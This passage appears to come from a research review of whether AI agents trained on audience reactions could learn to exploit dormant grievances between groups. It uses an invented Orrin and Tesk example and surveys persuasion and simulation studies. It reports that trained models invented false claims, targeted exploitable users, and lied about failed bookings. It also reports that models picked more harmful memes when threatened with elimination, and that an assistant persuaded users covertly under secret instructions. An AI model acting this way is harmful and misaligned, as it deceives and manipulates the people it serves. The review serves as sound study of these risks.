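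Chen and colleagues gave the models no information about the posters beyond what they had written. Assigning a model a political identity can change its responses a great deal. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models, which rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. On ordinary tweets, left-leaning and right-leaning personas' average ratings differed by less than 0.1. On tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, they differed by about 1 point. The gap also widened for news articles, though by less.

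The study did not compare the personas with real people, so the partisan gap may or may not be realistic. If it is exaggerated, an agent that practised on these personas would overestimate how well inflammatory language separates one group from another. Training on simulated audiences could teach the agent this error.

### Experiments that models predict well

Models are much better at predicting the average result of an experiment. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, which used 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and asked how these people would react to each message. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

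That kind of error need not hinder an optimizer, because a model that doubles every effect still ranks the best message first. The *Nature* study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content that would lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such messages but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from a list.

Newer models can forecast results that were not public when their training data ended. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave them the plans that economists had registered before running their studies. For papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for results that turned out to be harder to predict,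 so an agent could tell to some extent when to distrust its forecast.

These results are impressive, but they come from studies in which a researcher had already chosen what to test. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when the study plans were longer. An agent looking for a latent division has no such plan, and must first think of testing an issue such as the drowned valleys.

A fault line is also hard to predict because a message that exploits it affects groups differently. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and a forecast can get the average effect right but miss it. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The second figure is more relevant here, though GPT-4 is an old model and current ones may well do better. Vivalt's questions included effects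 on subgroups, but her headline error combines them with average effects.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the successful test closest to group conflict. GPT-4o played the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, one of which tested whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. The simulation matched the human results in all three experiments when participants decided alone. When they decided in groups, the simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. But the scenario told participants who the adversary was, so it didn't test the harder task of predicting which neighbours could become adversaries.

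No known test has measured how well models predict people's reactions to messages that turn neighbouring groups against each other. Such a test needs human results for comparison, and few exist, for ethical reasons. Researchers could use results from the experiment in which Croatian students listened to Serbian radio.

### Outside the West

*Simulating Public Opinion* describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of hundreds of field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies set outside the West. The broadest international test, Li and Ji's *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages.

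The simulated answers looked realistic: on a scale of 0 to 100, they were off from people's real answers by about 25 points on average, compared with about 23 for simple regressions fitted to human data. But the simulations' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, and the regressions' by only about 4. Countries with more realistic simulated answers did not have noticeably more accurate effect estimates (a correlation of 0.10). When Li and Ji chose the prompting method that gave the most realistic answers, the effect estimates got worse in eight of nine cases.

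A developer might therefore find that simulated Orrin voters match a survey well and still have little idea how real voters would respond to a message. The three models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may make smaller errors, but realistic answers would still not be a good test of whether they predict a message's effects accurately.

The simulated people were also too consistent. Among the human participants, climate beliefs and climate action were only weakly correlated, at 0.11. In one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and a prompt based on a psychological theory raised it to 0.75. An agent relying on these simulations would conclude that changing people's beliefs gets them to act, an effect the British petition experiment did not find.

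Even a very capable model can't learn much about a society's divisions if few records of them exist. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was still the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. People who are online tend to be richer, more educated and more urban, and they include many of the journalists, officials and emigrants who shape national debate. They may therefore have a disproportionate influence on the online record. The paper, which uses Mali and Ethiopia as case studies, also warns that gaps in African-language and training data could affect both influence campaigns and the defences against them.

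If most Tesk are online and most Orrin are not, a model's training text might describe the reservoir mainly as a triumph of Tesk engineering. The text from Orrin might come mostly from emigrants, whose views could differ a lot from those of people in the uplands. A safety test on a population simulated with that model could also give false reassurance. An agent might never mention the valleys in the test, because none of the simulated Orrin care about them, and then discover the grievance once it starts writing to real Orrin.

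Better data would make simulations more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies matched human responses 26% better than before the training. But countries with little online text have probably had few such experiments too. Local data that made a simulation more reliable would also make it more useful to a propagandist.

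A propagandist may not need the data, because someone who grew up in the uplands can tell an agent about the drowned valleys in one sentence. Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones, with local-language specialists providing context while software produces the content in volume. Gaps in a model's knowledge therefore protect only weakly against directed use. They protect better in the by-product route, where nobody supplies the theme, but only until the agent gets feedback from real Orrin voters.

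## What training for audience response rewards

Feedback from real voters would show an agent whether messages about the drowned valleys work. What the agent learned would depend on how its operator scored their reactions.

### One pair of messages, four scores

In this example with invented numbers, two messages promote the plan to repair the water pipes. Message A is about leaks, which bother everyone, and raises everyone's support by 4 points on a 100-point scale. Message B blames the Tesk for both the leaks and the drowned valleys. It raises support by 20 points among the 15% of people for whom the flooding is a live memory and lowers it by 2 points among the other 85%.

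| What the score measures | A: leaks | B: valleys | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in attitude | 4 | 0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 2 = 1.3 | A |
| Total reaction in either direction | 4 | 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7 | B |
| Change among the 15% alone | 4 | 20 | B |
| Gap opened between the two groups | 0 | 20 + 2 = 22 | B |

A score based on total reaction, such as the number of comments, rewards anger as well as approval. If message B repelled the 85% by 5 points instead of 2, its average would fall to −1.25 but its total reaction would rise to 7.25.

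On the average score, message B wins only if enough people hold the memory. If their share is m, it needs

20m − 2(1 − m) > 4, so 22m > 6, so m > 27%

Even with no backlash at all, the share would have to exceed 20%.

With targeting, appealing to the grievance can raise even the average score. An agent that could tell the two groups apart would send message B to the 15% and message A to everyone else, for an average gain of 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 4 = 6.4 points. It wouldn't have to identify people precisely, because message B does better than message A on any mailing list where more than 27% of people remember the flooding, which is less than twice their share of the population.

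Convergence therefore depends on the objective, the targeting and the backlash. If ten agents each send one message to the whole country to raise average support, they should all end up writing about leaks. Ten agents that try to get as many comments as possible should all end up writing about the valleys instead.

### Moloch's Bargain

The most direct evidence on how an audience score changes political messages comes from El and Zou's experiment of October 2025. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign statements, social media posts about news articles, and sales pitches. With rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate whichever of two messages was preferred by most of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. With text feedback, it also learned to predict what the personas thought of both messages. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages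 for several kinds of harmful content.

These are the election results. The vote share comes from contests against the untrained version of the same model, and the last two columns give the share of statements that GPT-4o flagged.

| Model and training | Vote share | Populist rhetoric | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
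| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | 50% | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

For social media, the contest was over which post a persona would like:

| Model and training | Share of likes | Disinformation | Unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
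| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama, untrained | 50% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |

The paper's abstract presents results from two different models as a single trade-off. It reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain is from Llama with text feedback, but both harms are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%, so the abstract understates one harm for Llama and overstates the other.

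The abstract's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from one model, whose disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% under the same training, even as its posts became more popular.

The two models' social media disinformation rates also moved closer together, from 1.7% and 7.8% before training to 4.8% and 5.5% after text feedback. That might be a small sign of convergence, perhaps toward an amount of added detail that the personas liked. But this is only two models, and their rates of populist rhetoric moved slightly further apart.

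GPT-4o's checks were also narrow. The disinformation check tested whether a message contained numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source material. It would flag a correct statistic that wasn't in the source but pass a false story with no numbers. The populism check tested for charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". A statement that the Tesk drowned the Orrin valleys could easily pass both.

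Populist rhetoric is still the most consistent result. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Populist rhetoric rose in all four new runs, by an average of 19%, while election disinformation did not change on average. Some of the individual increases could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain increases in all eight runs across both experiments. In one example, an untrained model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The enemy that training added came from a division that already dominated American politics.

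This experiment could hardly have revealed a latent fault line, because the audience had none. The two sample personas are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*, who share no history with a wronged group. The second audience had no religion, ethnicity or language. Majority voting would also have worked against a minority's grievance. If 3 of the 20 personas had remembered the flooding, message B would have lost 17 to 3, however strongly those three felt.

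El and Zou checked only the sales task with people. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. The simulated shoppers had preferred it at almost exactly the same rate. But product descriptions, such as one for a phone case, are unlikely to offend anyone, so the match is no evidence that simulated voters would predict a backlash.

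This kind of training takes little computing power. The reported experiments took about 75 hours in total on a single high-end chip. OpenAI's system blocked training GPT-4o-mini on the election task but allowed it on the social media task. Nobody can block such training for a model that people run on their own machines.

### Harder audiences and penalties

As of early December 2026, no one is known to have published a direct replication of the election experiment. The closest follow-up is the courtroom study by Wei and colleagues, who also tested how the audience's starting position affects what a model learns. Their neutral juror began with a 50% belief in guilt and their stubborn juror with 10%. After training, the smaller of their two main models used false information in 73% of cases against the neutral juror and in nearly all cases against the stubborn one. Against the stubborn juror,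 invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

If this carries over to politics, an agent would be most likely to use harmful tactics when ordinary arguments achieve little. It might never need to bring up the valleys to persuade the Orrin to accept repaired pipes, but it might do so to persuade them to accept a steep new water charge. Models trained only as prosecutors also invented more facts when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice.

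Wei and colleagues then tried to train persuasive models that behaved better. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. A penalty lasted longer. Leaving out the small formatting bonus, the new reward was

reward = change in juror's belief − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics used

This cut the use of such tactics by more than half but also limited how persuasive the models became. Their effect on the juror grew by about a quarter during training. When training rewarded only belief, it had grown by 76% for one model and more than doubled for the other. The best compromise combined the penalty with written guidance and examples of clean arguments from a stronger model.

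A penalty could also work on grievances. In the illustration, message B beats message A on total reaction by only 0.7 points, so a 1-point penalty for blaming a group would reverse the result. But if the score were the gap between groups, the penalty would have to exceed 22 points.

Recognizing what to penalize is harder. Wei and colleagues' judge could check each claim against a fixed list of evidence, but that check would not catch a grievance that is true. Better knowledge of the facts may not help either. When the researchers trained their models to recognize claims the models had made up, the models became almost perfect at it but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

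### Singling people out

The illustration suggests that an agent that can adapt its message to each person would have a reason to use the grievance on the few who respond to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed a model learning this kind of targeting. They trained Llama-3-8B to win approval from simulated users, including some who asked a therapy chatbot about drugs or violence. Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

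Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users and to advise everyone else properly. It identified them from hints in their background, such as dependence on the therapist. The result held when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility, so the model could apparently learn to use other details about a person. In principle, those details could include an Orrin surname or a birthplace near the reservoir.

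Such targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as it had before training. Filtering the training data sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In another scenario, a booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings. When a second model removed the lies from its training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. An agent penalized for naming the Tesk might similarly switch to hints that every Orrin understands.

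Williams and colleagues simulated the users and decided what the exploitable ones would reward. Their experiment therefore shows that a small model can find a responsive minority, but it does not show that real people with an old grievance are such a minority.

Training taught the model to agree strongly with users who asked about politics, whatever they believed. That would worsen divisions people already bring up, but it would be less likely to revive a latent one, because an Orrin voter who never mentions the reservoir gives the chatbot no opinion on it to agree with.

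*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training makes a model more agreeable when agreeable answers make up a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of all the answers the untrained model gives. Messages about the valleys would become more common under the same condition.

### Feedback from real users

Companies have also trained models on the reactions of real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, which used a sign of affection, the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers built a model to predict which answers would get one, then trained the assistant to raise that prediction along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

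In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% when training gave predicted hearts a small weight and by 28% when it gave them a larger one. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness and safety scores slipped, and when the weight on hearts was too high, the model began ending answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

So training on an audience score can push a model towards sweetness instead of conflict. But a heart records only affection, so an angry user can't raise the score the way an angry comment raises a comment count. The conversations were also private, and in private conversations there is rarely another group to attack.

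People seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the predictor sometimes scored correct refusals too low. This matters for directed use, because an assistant trained mainly on hearts might become more willing to write an attack on the Tesk for someone who asked for one.

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on clicks to suggest new wordings for advertisements. It learned from past cases where an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture and audience. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, those with this model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

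This is strong evidence that training on an audience's past behaviour can change what a real audience does. The trial mainly measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so it doesn't show whether the new wording was more or less honest. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use, and most businesses have little reason to insult some of their customers. A political campaign that sends different messages to different voters has less reason to avoid such insults.

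### What models assume audiences want

Training can reward only what a model writes. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election with untrained models and found that they most often appealed to credibility, emotion and logic. However, models may already assume that offensive material attracts attention.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated online market. The harmful options included slurs, mockery of ethnic or religious groups, and invented claims about public figures. When the researchers told the models they would be eliminated if they earned too little, the share of harmful choices rose in all ten, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share rose from 39% to 61%.

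The models behaved this way from the first round, so they hadn't learned it from the market. The designers had secretly made harmful memes the most rewarding in about 70% of cases, provided they suited the community, but moderators could remove them. Overall, the pressure lowered returns for six of the ten models, and in competitive tournaments the more ethical agents finished higher.

Agents that all begin with messages about the Tesk may therefore share an assumption from their training data, and real feedback might lead them away from the grievance.

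Feedback may also lead similar agents to behave differently. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all AI agents. Among the agents that posted toxic messages, 80% got slightly more engagement on their other posts, while 20% got far more on the toxic ones. If each agent had trained on its own engagement, most would have become more civil and a minority more hostile. Human audiences on real platforms may respond differently.

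### Scores that reward agreement

Some researchers have optimized for messages that people on different sides accept. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that reads several people's opinions on a question, drafts 16 statements, and selects the one with the highest predicted average agreement. People preferred its statements to those of simpler systems on both divisive and easier questions.

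A later system, the Habermas Machine, drafts a statement for a group, collects criticisms and revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and often moved towards a shared view after the discussion.

These results contradict any general claim that optimizing for human approval produces division. They fit the illustration, where message A scores best on average attitude. But the participants were helping to write a statement for their own group, and no rival was trying to win them over. A candidate who needs 51% of the vote gains less from a statement everyone can accept.

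An average can still favour a message that one group loves and another dislikes. A stricter score would require approval from both sides. Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers add context to posts, treats a note as helpful only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. In the illustration, the stricter score could be the change in whichever group responds worse. Message A would then score 4 and message B −2, and making the 15% still angrier would not raise message B's score.

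AI can do well on this kind of score. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, found that every ideological group rated notes written by language models more favourably than human ones. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a system that drafts many notes and picks the one a simulated jury of varied raters would find most helpful. Contributors rated its notes above the best human notes. Both results concern writing or selecting notes, but *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training models on predicted approval across divides.

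Requiring agreement protects only the groups whose reactions are included in the score. Suppose the score covers the Orrin and the Tesk but not a small community of coastal migrants. A message blaming the migrants for the leaks might raise support by 6 points among both groups, which would beat message A's 4. An agent trained on that score would learn to unite the two old rivals against the migrants.

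## Experiments in which AI tries to persuade people

Training can teach a model to blame the Tesk, but this does harm only if people respond to it. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly with ordinary policy questions in Britain and the United States.

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025. It included three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

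Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but received different training after that stage differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also optimized some models for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the effect of two open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

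That system is an optimizing agent whose score came from real people. Its messages came to include about one more checkable claim per conversation, and a slightly larger share of the claims were false. The analysis focused on factual claims, so it doesn't show whether attacks on groups also became more common.

Facts also did best when the researchers compared eight written strategies. An instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can." Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

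When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to make up evidence made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

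An agent trying to exploit an old grievance could fill a conversation with true details about the drowned valleys, such as dates and the names of officials. But facts probably persuade people partly because they are new, and every Orrin child already knows about the flooding, so these details may have less effect.

### Why tailoring adds so little

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the argument to the person. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. The other two used this kind of information in training, along with facts such as age, gender and party. On average across the methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

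Tailoring helps only if people differ in which message works best on them. In the invented campaign for water pipes, they differed so much that targeting raised the average gain by 60%. In the British experiments the improvement was about 5%, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as evidence that people respond to political arguments in fairly similar ways. If people also respond similarly to grievances, an agent gains little by working out who remembers the flooding, and a minority's grievance is less likely to raise its score.

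The average effect could be small even if the effect on a few people were large. In the invented campaign, the message about the valleys beat the message about leaks by 16 points among those who cared about the flooding. If they made up 2.7% of people, targeting them perfectly would raise the average by only 0.43 points. The models also had data on people's age and party, but not on whether their grandparents came from a flooded valley. So the result is evidence against finely targeted appeals in general, but weaker evidence about a small community with a strong shared memory.

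### Advertisements, debaters and fundraisers

Politicians already have ways to stir up resentment, so it matters whether AI persuades better than those do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by an average of 20.3 points across four models.

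The models moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video advertisement. The advertisement estimate comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left the video blank in this one. The comparison also favours AI because participants read about 600 words from the chatbot and typed replies, which takes much longer than watching an advertisement.

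In a second experiment, four models argued against whatever each participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people most, by 18.7 points, and Grok 4 least, by 11.8. All four did better when arguing for the immigrants' lower fees or a higher minimum wage than when arguing against them. Claude moved people 26.2 points when arguing for them and 11.8 when arguing against. This might mean that sympathy for outsiders is easier to increase than to reduce, but different people heard the two sides, and the figures combine the results for immigration and wages.

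The instruction to use facts, which had worked well in Britain, had no overall advantage here. It improved Claude's results but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. If the best tactic depends on the model, agents built on different models may not all converge on the same kind of message, even if they target the same audience and are scored the same way.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against people who persuade for sport or for a living. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The contests over opinion used British policy questions, with these results in points on a 100-point scale:

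| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

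AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the models understood their listeners better than the debaters did. It also did not test the different skill of a leader who knows which old story will anger an audience. Such a leader has followers who trust him, whereas everyone in the experiment was talking to a stranger.

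The effects had mostly faded by the time of follow-up surveys five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A party can keep repeating its message, as the Freedom Party did in Austria, but researchers know little about how the effects of repeated messages add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that a single partisan article or video clip could affect opinion for up to a week. They concluded that detecting a cumulative effect from several would require an unrealistic number of participants.

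### From opinion to action

In the British petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant went to a real petition website and entered their name and email address. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The petitions supported causes including nuclear disarmament, pig welfare and asylum seekers' right to work.

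Giving people facts had changed their opinions a lot, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping someone plan when and how to act and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the strategies. Versions of the conversation that taught people more changed opinions more but did not produce more signatures.

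The near-zero correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing is only weak evidence that persuasion and mobilization differ. With only 15 versions of the conversation to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Better evidence is that signing rose mainly among people who already supported the petition.

A society that is already divided has such people. In a town with 1,000 Orrin adults, 150 might already blame the Tesk for the valleys. If an agent raised attendance at an anti-Tesk rally by 20 percentage points among those 150, 30 more people would attend without anyone's opinion changing, so a safety test that measured only opinions would not detect the effect.

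Signing a petition is very different from committing violence, though, because it takes a minute, is legal and carries almost no risk. Even within the first petition study, the effect was small when the task took more effort. Participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, and the conversations added only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the petition on child poverty.

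Persuading people to give away money is a somewhat harder test. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked with AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But the money was a windfall and the charity was popular. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

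Someone who joins an attack risks death or prison, and usually needs to know that others will join too. In Rwanda, most of the perpetrators Straus interviewed said somebody had recruited them in person, and the radio station RTLM may have helped killers coordinate. A private chat with an AI doesn't recruit people in person or help them coordinate. The petition results therefore support predictions about signatures, small donations and perhaps rallies, but not about massacres. Some acts that assist violence are an exception because they take no more effort than signing a petition, such as telling militias already active in a town where a neighbour lives.

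### The exposure bottleneck

All of these experiments paid people for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade people. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

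The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

Many people in the covert group never saw the campaign's message. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home screen to create more opportunities to bring it up. By the end, 40% of the group still had not seen it mentioned.

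Low exposure explains only part of the result. The covert instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

for the people who met the argument, which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They were also often weeks old by the time of the final survey, while people who had the open conversation answered immediately afterwards. More frequent exposure didn't seem to help. The users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more.

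Longer or more frequent remarks would be easier to notice. Even with this restrained campaign, users were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If one message persuades 10% of 1,000 people and another persuades 1% of 100,000, the second persuades ten times as many people. An AI agent that writes very persuasively but has no audience may therefore be less dangerous than a mediocre one with a popular channel.

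### Would a grievance spread any better?

In some ways, basic income is a reasonable stand-in for a latent fault line. People know about both but seldom bring them up, so a covert agent would struggle to find a chance to raise either. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it fits into ordinary conversations about work and money. Only 0.3% of conversations on their platform concerned immigration. If every user were equally likely to raise it, only about one in five would do so at all in 80 conversations, the minimum they were paid to have over eight weeks.

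They also chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. People may be harder to persuade about a neighbouring group, because they learned their opinions of it from their families and have friends who share them.

An agent exploiting a grievance might be more persuasive than the covert assistant, because it could agree with people who already felt wronged, whereas the assistant argued against what its users believed. A drought would also give the agent more chances to persuade Orrin farmers, because they would ask about water more often. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether such an agent would get people to act.

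The covert assistant had no special training in persuasion. A company that used such training might achieve more, but it would still need people to hear the argument.

### Conversations that reduce hostility

AI's ability to change minds can also reduce division. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. After discussing environmental policy for ten minutes, Democrats rated Republicans 29 out of 100 for warmth, while Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot rated them 17.

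People were also more willing to have this conversation than one with a real opponent. Participants would spend almost ten minutes contemplating their own death to avoid talking for three minutes with a human from the other party, but only about five minutes to avoid the chatbot. Talking with the chatbot about immigration made people somewhat more willing to talk with a real opponent; 67% chose to do so, compared with 61% in the control group.

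Most of the warmth disappeared within a week. The chatbot seems to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican mildly favoured them. The simulated Republican was more hostile to these products than real Republicans are, but less hostile than Democrats had imagined. If a model learned about the Orrin mainly from their angriest writers, its simulated Orrin might be worse than the Tesk had imagined, and the same exercise could increase hostility.

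The closest test of whether AI can sharpen a group boundary is by Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* They analysed conversations between GPT-4o and 658 white Americans about immigrants from Latin America. The chatbot told some participants that immigrants and other Americans belong to one group, and told others that immigrants can be both American and Latin American. Both approaches reduced participants' sense that immigrants are a separate group by about 0.3 standard deviations. A third version stressed cultural differences and had no detectable effect. If it did increase the sense of separateness, the increase was probably not much more than half the size of the first version's reduction.

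That asymmetry is encouraging, but there are other explanations for it. Many Americans have already heard the case that immigrants are different, so hearing it again may add little. The chatbot's instructions also favoured arguments over emotional appeals, and it had no past grievance to remind people of. The calming versions changed how participants thought, but none of the three versions had a significant effect on how many signed up for news from organizations that help immigrants.

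In one experiment, AI was about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With most of its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

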